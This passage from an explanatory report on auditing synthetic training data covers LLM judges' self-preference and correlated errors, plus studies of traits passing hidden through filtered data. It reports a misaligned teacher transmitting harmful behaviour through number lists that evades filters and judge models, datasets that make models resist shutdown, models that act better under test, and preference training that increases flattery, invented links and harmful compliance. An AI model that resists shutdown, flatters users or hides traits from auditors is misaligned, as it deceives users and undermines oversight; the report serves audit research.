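Some of the 12.9 points may be general leniency, because the comparison doesn't include how Command A graded everyone else's texts. GPT called 97.2% of all pairs even-handed and Gemini 85.9%, and Command A agreed with GPT much more than with Gemini. An auditor can separate the two effects by subtracting one difference from another:

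self-preference = (judge − other judges, on the judge's own texts) − (judge − other judges, on all other texts)

If Command A had also graded other models' pairs 5 points more generously than the other judges did, its preference for its own texts would be 7.9 points. Either way, the researchers had good reason not to use it as their main judge.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four tested model families preferred answers from their own family. It links much of this preference to the probability the judge assigns to the text. The auditor should therefore choose a judge from a different developer, not just a different model.

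### How many judges is a panel worth?

Suppose k judges rate the same text. Each judge's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is

(kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²) / k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The first term adds up the judges' own variances. The second adds the covariance rσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of judges. With n fully independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

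n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and n equals k. If the judges always make the same errors, r is 1 and the panel counts as only one judge. As the panel grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges labelled 1,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, the same task as in SNLI. For each pair, 100 people had already chosen a label, and Kohli counted a judge's answer as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number is

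9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

With the same correlation, five judges would count as 1.95 independent judges, a hundred would count as 2.52, and no panel could count as more than 2.56.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

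All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although independent voting would have produced fewer than one such item on average. In about half of these, the judges saw a contradiction and most people didn't. Some of these errors are debatable, because 36 of the 51 items came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, because the effective number of independent judges was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

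### Attempts to make the votes more independent

Kohli repeated the test with other prompts, settings and tasks:

| Change | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Reworded question | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Answer options in reverse order | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| More randomness in the answers | 2.17 | 71.8% |
| Written reasoning before the answer | 1.94 | 69.2% |
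| Inference from photo captions | 2.35 | 77.7% |
| Choosing the more plausible explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 1.99 | 92.7% |

Written reasoning made the judges' errors more alike. On the last three tasks, the best single judge was more accurate than the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, though an auditor would need correct labels to identify that judge.

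Weighting the votes hardly helped. On the original task, giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weights that accounted for the correlations raised it to 72.4%, but lowered accuracy on the task with plausible explanations from 88.7% to 86.2%.

Choosing judges from different families didn't solve the problem either. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. Kohli also kept only the best judge from each family, but the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. These seven judges had an effective number of 1.93, compared with 2.09 for an average panel of seven from the original nine.

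*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also tested juries that combined judges from different families. These juries were less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors had been independent. All the judges had the same prompt, so the result doesn't show whether different prompts would have helped.

Asking the same model several times adds even less. Yang and colleagues estimated an error correlation of 0.944 to 0.972 between repeated votes by Alibaba's Qwen3 models on one benchmark. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95), or 1.04, independent votes. For the MiniMax models, the correlation was about 0.66 to 0.71, so five votes counted as roughly 1.3 to 1.4 independent votes.

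A panel of people would probably be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. But Kohli drew the labels at random from each item's pool of 100, so the estimate ignores any tendency of two people to make the same kinds of errors, and the real figure could be lower.

### Errors that the effective number leaves out

When judges rate a text's lean, a judge's error is the difference between its rating and the text's true lean, which the auditor has to estimate from human ratings. The correlation between the judges' ratings can't replace r in the formula, because two perfect judges' ratings would have a correlation of 1 even though neither judge made any errors.

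The effective number of judges also doesn't account for constant errors, because adding a constant to a judge's ratings doesn't change the correlations between judges. If every judge rates every text half a point too far towards the tenant, the panel's average is wrong by half a point, however many judges there are.

Extra judges make the ratings of single texts more reliable, but in an audit of a whole dataset they mainly show whether different judges arrive at different averages. If there are 1,000 texts, each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, and errors on different texts are unrelated, the average lean has a standard error of 0.03 points with one judge and 0.02 with a panel worth 2.18 independent judges. Both are negligible next to a constant error of half a point.

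Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, found an error shared by two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored answers about abortion from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal). On 145 answers from a pilot, GPT's scores averaged 0.68 points below a human coder's, and Claude's 0.40 points below. Timoneda attributes this to the scoring instructions, which placed "legal with limits" lower on the scale than the coder did. Because both judges scored too low, comparing them only with each other would have revealed just the 0.28-point difference between their averages. Timoneda was the only human coder, so the human scores may also be partly at fault.

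### Agreement by topic

In the main study, the same two judges scored about 16,000 answers from six AI systems. Their scores had an overall correlation of 0.923, but the correlation differed greatly between topics.

| Topic | Answers scored by both | Correlation | Average difference in points | Differences of 3 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple on pizza | 3,222 | 0.968 | 0.53 | 0.3% |
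| Catalan independence | 1,891 | 0.957 | 0.78 | 2.3% |
| Climate change | 4,657 | 0.957 | 0.12 | 0.5% |
| Abortion | 1,377 | 0.916 | 0.52 | 1.8% |
| Nazism | 2,606 | 0.877 | 0.41 | 7.4% |
| Gun control | 2,323 | 0.400 | 1.44 | 21.8% |
| All | 16,076 | 0.923 | 0.55 | 5.0% |

A low correlation can simply mean that the texts are alike, as in the earlier comparison of human ratings. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the average difference between the judges' scores was also largest for gun control. This topic accounted for 507 of the 806 answers on which the scores differed by at least three points. Someone who checked only how the judges classified the answers about guns would have missed this problem, because they agreed 96.2% of the time on whether an answer refused to take a side, took one as an opinion or presented it as fact.

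Two judges' scores can correlate strongly across a mix of topics even if they are unrelated within each topic. Suppose half the texts are on a topic that both judges score 2 on average, and half are on a topic that both score 8 on average. Within each topic, the judges' scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between topics adds a shared variance of 9, so the overall correlation is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. The auditor therefore needs to calculate agreement separately for each topic.

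Judges sometimes disagree because of the task they are given. Timoneda's judges saw each answer without the question. When a system replied "Yes" to "was it evil or not?", one judge often gave the answer a 5 for condemning Nazism and the other a 0, although in context it deserved a 10. When these answers were read in context, two systems no longer appeared to have softened their condemnation. In a separate pilot, an ambiguous scoring rule produced a correlation of −0.17 between the judges' scores, which rose to 0.73 after Timoneda reworded the rule.

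### Strict and lenient judges

Judges can agree on which of two datasets leans more and still disagree about how much either leans. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four models rate 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. One article in each pair came from Wikipedia and the other from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. The scale ran from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The table gives the average distance from zero, whatever the direction:

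| Judge | Articles rated neutral | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 25.0% | 0.946 | 0.707 | 0.239 |
| Grok | 67.8% | 0.424 | 0.383 | 0.041 |
| Mistral | 82.9% | 0.284 | 0.192 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek | 86.9% | 0.203 | 0.127 | 0.076 |

All four judges rated Grokipedia as more biased. But an auditor using only Claude would report that three-quarters of the articles were biased, while one using only DeepSeek would report 13%. The four ratings were identical only 24% of the time, but were within one point of each other 88% of the time.

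Grok's average scores for Grokipedia and Wikipedia differed less than the other judges' did. Strictness doesn't explain this, because the difference was also smallest in relative terms. Grok's average was 11% higher for Grokipedia, compared with 34% for Claude, 48% for Mistral and 60% for DeepSeek. Grok may have scored its own writing leniently, or it may be worse at telling biased articles from neutral ones.

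The agreement on direction is useful evidence, particularly because it includes Grok, but the four models could share a reason for preferring Wikipedia. The prompt defined neutrality in terms inspired by Wikipedia's policy. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, so the definition probably doesn't explain the preference. They haven't compared the judges with human raters.

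### Choosing a panel and checking it

The auditor should first exclude the generator, its relatives and any model trained on its output, as far as developers disclose these connections. A few hundred texts with human ratings are enough to estimate how strongly the remaining candidates' errors correlate, and Kohli's estimates stabilized after 200 to 300 items. Two judges with weakly correlated errors can be more useful than five with strongly correlated ones. In Kohli's panel, the errors of Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.161, so the pair was equivalent to 1.72 independent judges, close to the average of 1.69 for three judges from the panel.

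Kohli recommends caution when the effective number is less than half the number of judges. This rule is stricter for larger panels. Nine judges fail it when their correlation r exceeds 0.125, but three judges fail only when r exceeds 0.5. At r = 0.391, three judges would pass and nine would fail, even though the nine have a higher effective number. Reporting the effective number itself avoids this problem.

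Asking the judges different questions may also help. One judge could rate the lean directly, while another reads two texts and chooses the one that favours the tenant more. A misunderstanding of one question would then be less likely to affect both judges. This is plausible but unproven, because Kohli gave each new wording to all nine judges. The auditor should compare the answers before averaging them, since the two questions may not measure the same thing.

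Human labels are most useful where the judges disagree. In Kohli's main test, 251 of the majority vote's 280 errors were among the 681 items with any disagreement. In *Clash of Languages*, Gemini labelled 258 pairs of texts as imbalanced that GPT labelled as consistent. The researchers checked 12 of these pairs against the instructions and agreed with Gemini on 11. Command A's labels usually matched GPT's, so a majority vote would probably have got most of these cases wrong.

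Discarding the items judges disagree on can bias the results. Timoneda excluded answers that the judges had classified differently. Among the remaining answers, DeepSeek appeared to refuse 90% of the time when users asked about pineapple on pizza without giving their own view. When GPT-5.5 alone classified all the answers, the refusal rate was only 18%. The judges disagreed about whether joking replies expressed an opinion, so excluding the disputed answers left mainly the clear refusals.

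People should also label a random sample of the texts on which the judges agree. All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. At that error rate, a random sample of 50 unanimous items would contain at least one error more than 99% of the time.

Finally, the auditor should report each judge's results separately, by topic. Timoneda recalculated every result with each judge alone, which showed that one finding about Grok and gun control was no longer statistically significant when only Claude scored the answers. In this invented example from the rent dialogues, positive numbers favour the tenant:

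| Topic | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Evictions | +1.3 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.3 |

The averages are the same, but only the result for deposits is consistent across judges. For evictions, the judges disagree on which side the texts favour, so people should read a sample of those dialogues before the developer changes any.

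## Which faults can pass all three checks?

A label leak can escape all three checks if no listed feature captures it, as with the code words that give away a label only in combination. The checks can also miss flaws in the generator's texts that affect both labels equally, and sound texts that pass on one of the generator's traits to the model trained on them.

### Answers cut off after five tokens

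Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, set out to measure the biases of language models acting as judges. Each item paired a right answer with a wrong one, and the judge had to choose the one faithful to the source. DeepSeek wrote both answers for the Turkish items, which were about short Wikipedia passages, and the English items came from HaluEval. The judges were DeepSeek, Gemini and Z.ai's GLM.

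GLM's selection accuracy was 0.64 in Turkish and 0.96 in English, so it seemed to have trouble with Turkish. Ballı then did what a careful researcher would do:

1. He enlarged the sample from 50 Turkish items to 500. The first 50 had given 0.54. With 500, the 95% interval was 0.60 to 0.68, still far below the English figure.
2. He looked for a mechanism. GLM split Turkish words into fewer pieces than the other judges did, so its tokenizer was an unlikely cause. Its developers' reports described training data that was mostly Chinese and English, which seemed a better explanation.
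3. He had Gemini write a second set of Turkish answers. GLM scored 1.00 on these and 0.61 on 200 of DeepSeek's items, so he concluded that GLM had a problem with DeepSeek's writing in particular.
4. He compared lengths. DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. He reasoned that such short answers give a judge little to go on, which would hurt the weakest judge most.

Then he read roughly twenty of DeepSeek's texts. Most were stock openers, such as the Turkish for "of course", that stopped almost immediately. None of the supposedly wrong answers were usable. Of these, 81.0% were such openers, 12.2% repeated the right answer word for word, and 6.8% were fragments.

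The program applied the same five-token limit to every response it requested through DeepSeek's interface. That was enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but it cut off every answer DeepSeek wrote as a generator. Gemini's answers went through separate code without this limit. After Ballı raised the limit for generation to 300 tokens and told the generator to leave out openers, 98.8% of the wrong answers were usable and GLM scored 1.00 on 80 items.

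(His methods section defines the selection measure as how often a judge repeats its choice when the labels change from A and B to 1 and 2, so these figures may describe consistency more than accuracy. The share of right answers that GLM chose, a separate measure, rose from 0.845 to 0.99.)

The fault also distorted a real preference. Ballı showed the judges the same correct answer with and without a bullet point. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when the Turkish answer had one or two words, and 81% of the time when it had 16 or more. Anyone relying on the truncated texts would have got the direction of this preference wrong.

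### Would a check on the texts have found it?

A surface-feature classifier might well have missed the fault. The limit cut off right and wrong answers alike, and both averaged 2.1 words, so length didn't separate the labels. Judges of slant would have had no sides to compare.

A near-duplicate search of the answers alone would probably have found the same few openers again and again. In a search of whole items, a two-word answer would hardly have affected the similarity, because each item also had its own passage of up to 80 words. An auditor should therefore search each generated field separately as well as the complete items.

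Ballı concludes that summary statistics can't reveal this kind of fault and that someone has to read the texts. His case supports only part of this. The larger sample and the swap of generators measured the judges' behavior rather than the texts, though the swap did correctly trace the problem to DeepSeek's answers. The length comparison did measure the texts, and it plainly showed the truncation, but he explained it away. If he had compared the two-word average with the length he expected from the prompt, he would probably have found the fault then. His later work supports this inference, because he counted the broken answers with a program that used a list of openers, a three-word limit and a comparison with the right answer.

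A program can therefore find such faults once someone knows what to count and treats an unusual count as a possible problem. Reading the data has the advantage that nobody has to guess beforehand what is wrong.

### The test oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. A sorting program has a simple one, because a second program can check that the output contains the same numbers as the input and that each is at least as large as the one before. Many programs have none, a difficulty called the test oracle problem. When a language model is asked to write a plausible wrong answer, someone usually has to understand the text to tell whether the model succeeded.

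Ballı argues that wrong answers made by a fixed rule are easier to check. To demonstrate this, he had a program change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, but planted a fault that made it skip some sentences at random. Comparing each output with its original identified all 20 skipped sentences and all 30 changed ones, without a model or a human reader.

The perfect score was guaranteed, because a skipped sentence is by definition identical to its original. The experiment shows that this design allows a check that takes little work, but the planted fault was easier to find than the real one. On the real dataset, the same comparison would have caught only the 12.2% of wrong answers that copied the right one.

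The comparison also shows that a sentence changed, but not whether it became false. If a sentence correctly says that a village has at least 300 residents, changing the number to 200 leaves it true. Ballı acknowledges that rule-generated errors can be unnatural and include only the kinds that someone thought to program.

Minimal pairs give synthetic scenarios part of the same benefit. If the generator records that "failed" became "passed" in the sprinkler story, a program can check that the two versions differ only there. A person or a judge model still has to decide whether the labels are right.

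### How many texts to read

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw texts from every generation condition before calculating anything else. A condition is one combination of generator, language and prompt template. If a share p of the texts is faulty, the chance that n random texts include no faulty one is (1 − p)^n. To find at least one with probability C, the reader needs

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

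| Share of faulty texts | Texts needed for a 99% chance | Chance with 20 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 13 | 99.9% |
| 20% | 21 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 44 | 87.8% |
| 5% | 90 | 64.2% |
| 1% | 459 | 18.2% |

Twenty texts are enough to detect a broken pipeline but not an occasional error. Sampling from each condition matters because one setting can break one condition and leave the others intact. Suppose a dataset has ten conditions of equal size and every text in one of them is broken. Twenty texts drawn at random from the whole dataset would miss that condition 12% of the time, while one text from each condition would always include a broken one.

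The formula assumes that the reader recognises a faulty text. A reader can easily spot a sentence that breaks off, but no single text looks wrong when the fault is a correlation between deadlines and labels across the dataset.

Ballı also recommends reporting the average length of the texts in each condition and the share that are copies or stubs. He says developers should fix or leave out any condition where that share reaches 10%. He admits that he didn't apply his own rule to the English items, which he trusted because HaluEval is well known. Answer length is nearly enough to identify the label in HaluEval, so GLM's 0.96 in English may partly reflect length.

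### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Reading helps only if the fault is visible in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) reported that a model can acquire another model's traits by training on data the other model generated, even when the data is unrelated to those traits. The paper calls the model that generates the data the teacher and the model trained on it the student.

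In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, to tell GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls. They then had it continue lists of numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything else. Another copy of the same model at first named the owl as its favourite animal in 12% of its answers. Once the researchers had trained it on 10,000 of the remaining replies, it did so in over 60%. Training on number lists from a model without the owl prompt had no comparable effect.

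The same happened with a more worrying trait. Training on insecure code had made one teacher give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number lists this teacher produced. A judge model still rated almost 10% of the answers from the student trained on those lists as misaligned (harmful or hostile to people), compared with less than 1% for the students of harmless teachers.

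The researchers looked for traces of the traits in the filtered data. They read the most frequent outputs, used a judge model to look for references to the traits, and put the examples in a model's prompt instead of training it on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits.

They also prove that some transfer is to be expected when teacher and student start with the same parameters. For squared error, the argument is short. Suppose one small training step d turned the starting model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the student's training prompts change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A small step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJd, and

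d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about, unless Jd is zero. This argument does not apply if the two models started with different parameters. The theorem does not give the size of the effect. It also assumes that a training step produced the trait, but the owl teacher got its preference from a prompt.

### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

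Number lists are unusual training data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary sentences, which a teacher model had to paraphrase without changing their meaning. Claude wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects other than animals, and the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased them with a system prompt telling it to love a certain animal. For a second dataset, the teacher had to paraphrase hostile sentences about that animal, such as one that called dolphins vicious bullies.

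Gisler and colleagues kept only paraphrases that a judge model scored above 0.95 for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also removed refusals and comments and, in the dataset on other subjects, any paraphrase that contained a word from a list of words related to the animal. A second judge rechecked samples of the accepted paraphrases for dolphins and eagles and rejected about 1% to 2%. The researchers found that seven of the rejected dolphin paraphrases, or 0.3% of the dolphin sample, softened or reversed the hostility.

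They trained students on 10,000 paraphrases each and compared them with students of a teacher that had no favourite animal. The table gives the difference in how often they named the animal as their favourite:

| Animal | Sentences on other subjects | Hostile sentences about the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
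| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect. The significance tests account for differences between the 50 test questions but not between training runs, so the small effects are less certain than they look. Gisler and colleagues also note that the hostile sentences may have exerted little pressure of their own, because the neutral teacher's paraphrases of them didn't reduce the preference for dolphins or eagles. A dataset that asked for opinions might have exerted more pressure.

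The hostile dolphin sentences are close to the worst case for a judge of slant. A judge asked whether these texts favour dolphins would correctly say that they are strongly against them, yet the student trained on the texts came to like dolphins more. A surface-feature classifier wouldn't help because the texts have no labels to leak, and near-duplicate detection wouldn't help because the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences would be just as repetitive.

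The signal must still be somewhere in the wording, since the system prompt was the only intended difference between the teachers. A classifier trained on both sets of paraphrases might tell them apart. But an auditor normally has only one set, and finding a difference in wording wouldn't show what a student would learn from it.

### Gradients as a possible signal

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, used the model that was going to be trained to look for the signal. They gave some teachers a favourite animal through a system prompt and others through a steering vector, which is added to the model's internal activations while it writes. They then ran the teachers' number lists through the original model and calculated the average gradient, which indicates how its activations would have to change to make the lists more likely.

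With steered teachers, the gradient correlated with the vector that had created the preference, clearly in Gemma 2B and more weakly in Llama 3.1 8B. With prompted teachers, the gradients showed no sign of the preferences in either model, although the students of these teachers acquired them too. The activations showed no sign of the preferences with either kind of teacher.

This isn't yet a usable audit. The researchers recognised the right direction by comparing it with steering vectors they already had, and they write that they would otherwise have been unlikely to identify the signal. An auditor with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't have these vectors, and any set they did have might not include one for the teacher's trait.

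### How far does the effect reach?

The effect is strongest when the teacher and student come from the same base model. Among the GPT models that Cloud and colleagues tested, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and these two reportedly started from the same parameters.

There is some evidence that traits can transfer between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama model never named the cat in 1,000 answers before training, but did so in a few percent of answers afterwards. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named it in 57% to 80%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes such gaps to the internal direction that carries a trait being partly specific to each model.

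A dataset's effect also depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues trained Qwen students on the same 25,800 number lists in two ways. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they adjusted all of its parameters, and 87% of the time when they used the smallest version of LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. No check of the dataset alone could have distinguished these outcomes, because the dataset was the same.

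Feng, Springer and colleagues showed that the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, since full training also passed on the preference when they used 500,000 lists. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that it does. Nief and colleagues' results also suggest that a test with the wrong system prompt could miss the trait entirely. They trained a student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student's answers mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time with that prompt, but 0.9% of the time with Qwen's usual prompt.

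Results differ between studies for some models. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time. Different training settings may explain this.

Most experiments have used simple traits, such as a favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that a model can pass on skills too. They trained a Qwen model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests. They removed anything related to counting letters or spelling, then trained another copy of the original model on the answers. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A model from another family didn't improve when trained on such answers.

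Not all of their results apply to a dataset of texts. In several experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which contain far more information than the token the teacher wrote. One student learned to imitate a small mathematical function from these probabilities, but when given only the written tokens, it learned the answer format and nothing about the function. Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established how much such transfer matters in real training.

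### When a better judge finds the traces

In some experiments, the trait was less well hidden than it seemed. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model that has a strong preference for something, such as Catholicism, answers everyday requests, and a judge model removes every answer that hints at the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire it, even if they come from a different model family than the teacher.

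Feng, Springer and colleagues checked one of these filtered datasets with a newer judge. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence", and the new judge rejected about half of those, compared with 2% of the rest. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with this judge, students trained with the smallest version of LoRA named Catholicism about half as often. This was a single run, but it suggests an auditor who finds nothing should try a stronger judge before deciding the signal is invisible.

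Traits also pass between model families through ordinary training data. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) collected answers to 20,000 general prompts from a Qwen model that often repeats Chinese state positions. A filter found only four examples that touched on sensitive Chinese topics. After training on the rest, a Llama model denied about 35% of documented facts on those topics, up from about 1%. Conmy thinks subliminal learning is an unlikely cause because the models are unrelated, and mentions more general political content as a possible cause. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly.

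Conmy then added 660 questions about China to the training data. The student denied 48% of the facts when the Qwen model wrote the answers, but only about 5% when a more honest model from another family wrote them. The two datasets were otherwise identical.

### Records and tests of the generator

If the texts don't reveal a trait, the auditor can still examine the model that wrote them. Gisler and colleagues suggest that examining the model and using records of where data came from may work where filters fail. Cloud and colleagues also call for tracking the origins of models and data.

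The record for each text should include the generator's exact version, system prompt and settings, and any model that later rewrote the text. A developer can then see whether the generator and the new model share a base model, in which case hidden transfer is most likely. If a generator later turns out to have a bad trait, the developer can find everything it wrote and replace it. Records are less useful for data from outside suppliers, who may not know or disclose which models wrote it.

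The auditor should test the generator with the system prompt it had while writing. The owl teacher was an ordinary GPT-4.1 nano with a few sentences added to its system prompt, so a test without those sentences would have found nothing unusual. The questions should also cover more than one trait of each kind. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which studied favourite colours and other traits, found that students also pick up traits similar to the teacher's. A test for the teacher's own trait can miss these.

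Choosing a generator from another model family makes hidden transfer less likely, but Conmy's experiments show that some traits still transfer. Someone could also hide a signal in a dataset deliberately, so data of unknown origin deserves more caution even when it passes every check. Testing the generator can reveal only the traits that someone thought to test for, and a model may behave better in a test than elsewhere.

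## Do audit findings predict what a model learns?

A leak or a slant in a dataset matters for training only if the model learns it. A model that already understands embezzlement, for example, might ignore the deadlines in the workplace scenarios. A model can also learn something that none of the auditor's features describe, as in subliminal learning.

The TruthfulQA test with reversed cues is some evidence that leaks carry over into what a model learns, but it used simple classifiers on top of unchanged models. An auditor has to either predict the effects of full training or run it to find out.

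### Forecasts from reading the data

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well readers can predict a dataset's side effects. They used 64 datasets of about 150 examples each, all with a known side effect, such as making a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century. Machine-learning researchers read a dataset and chose which of eight behaviours it would cause. They were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, because many of the datasets cause several of the behaviours.

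GPT-5.6 Sol's score is less impressive than it looks, because about 67% of the datasets made a model more likely to resist being shut down and GPT-5.6 Sol relied heavily on that answer. Someone who always gave it would have beaten the researchers. But GPT-5.6 Sol did get some information from the texts, since it named the specific behaviour that Ye and colleagues had in mind 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing.

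Reading the data isn't always enough to predict what a model learns, because the effect also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), fine-tuning a model to show one behaviour also increased a second behaviour that the data didn't teach, but only when earlier training had linked the two.

Memorisation seems easier to forecast. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) predicts which passages a model will be able to reproduce word for word, using features of the untrained model and the results of a single fine-tuning run. The same classifier worked for other subjects, model families and model sizes.

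### Predictive data debugging

In June 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, announced a way to forecast the effects of preference data, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one for each prompt. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The experiments mainly used Dolci, an open dataset with about 260,000 answer pairs, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

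The forecast takes five steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features, processes the prompt and both answers. One feature might respond to praise, another to web links.
2. For each pair, a program subtracts each feature's strength in the rejected answer from its strength in the preferred one.
3. The program groups features that tend to vary together, since one behaviour can involve many narrow features. This produces kinds of prompt, such as speculative physics questions, and kinds of difference between answers, such as more praise.
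4. For each combination of the two, it calculates Δ, the average difference for prompts of that kind minus the average difference for all other prompts.
5. It ranks the combinations by Δ, and a language model describes the groups in words.

Suppose preferred answers to physics questions score 0.30 higher on praise than rejected ones, and preferred answers to all other questions score 0.05 higher. The difference, Δ, is 0.25, so we would predict that training will make the model praise people more when they ask about physics. Subtracting the 0.05 helps because preferred answers may contain more praise simply because they are longer.

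Another version of the method looks for trends across the whole dataset. It groups pairs by the topics in either answer, then checks which answer the labels favour.

The method resembles a surface-feature audit with the labels "preferred" and "rejected". The main difference is that its features come from inside a model and can reflect meaning, so nobody has to list them in advance.

### How accurate were Goodfire's forecasts?

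To score the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues gave prompts from Dolci to Llama 3.1 8B before and after DPO. They measured the features in both sets of answers and compared the changes with the forecasts. R², the share of the variation that the forecasts account for, was 0.9 for trends across the dataset and 0.58 for particular kinds of prompt.

Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports only the fit of 0.9, but three of its four case studies concern particular kinds of prompt, where the fit was 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues had expected a weaker fit there, because each kind often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

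The test conditions also made prediction easier, because the prompts came from the training data and the same tool measured both the forecast and the outcome. A high R² therefore doesn't show how the model will behave on different prompts, or whether the descriptions of the features are right.

Separate tests of behaviour confirmed several of the findings:

- After DPO, models complied with harmful requests more often. In some Dolci pairs, the preferred answer goes along with such a request because it is framed as fiction, while the rejected answer refuses.
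- The model praised users for pseudo-profound questions about physics. General tests of flattery showed little change, so they would have missed this.
- It added more links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all of the links were invented.
- It wrote more willingly about characters who relax in a pond and pass gas that kills the fish.

In its own account of these findings, Ai2 (2026), the research institute that made Dolci, says that few researchers would have thought to test for the fish stories. It adds that the work depended on access to the individual pairs and to versions of the model from before and after preference training.

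Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method, which it is building into Silico, its platform for developing models. Goodfire's announcement says the method has an important advantage over having a language model read the data, but gives no figures for that comparison.

The researchers also planted mentions of goblins in 5% of the training data, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. According to the announcement, the method found the goblins and removed their effect. But the experiment in the paper tests only removal, because the researchers already knew which trait they had planted and built their goblin detector from examples written for that purpose.

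### Data2Behavior

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, propose a forecast that needs no preference labels. They call the task Data2Behavior. Their method runs each training text through the untrained model and records the activations at the last token, h. It averages these over all n texts:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

It then asks the untrained model a test question, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and adds the average to the model's activations a while it answers:

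new activations = a + αh̄

The number α sets the strength. For example, the share of answers that name a panda is the forecast of how often the model will name one after training.

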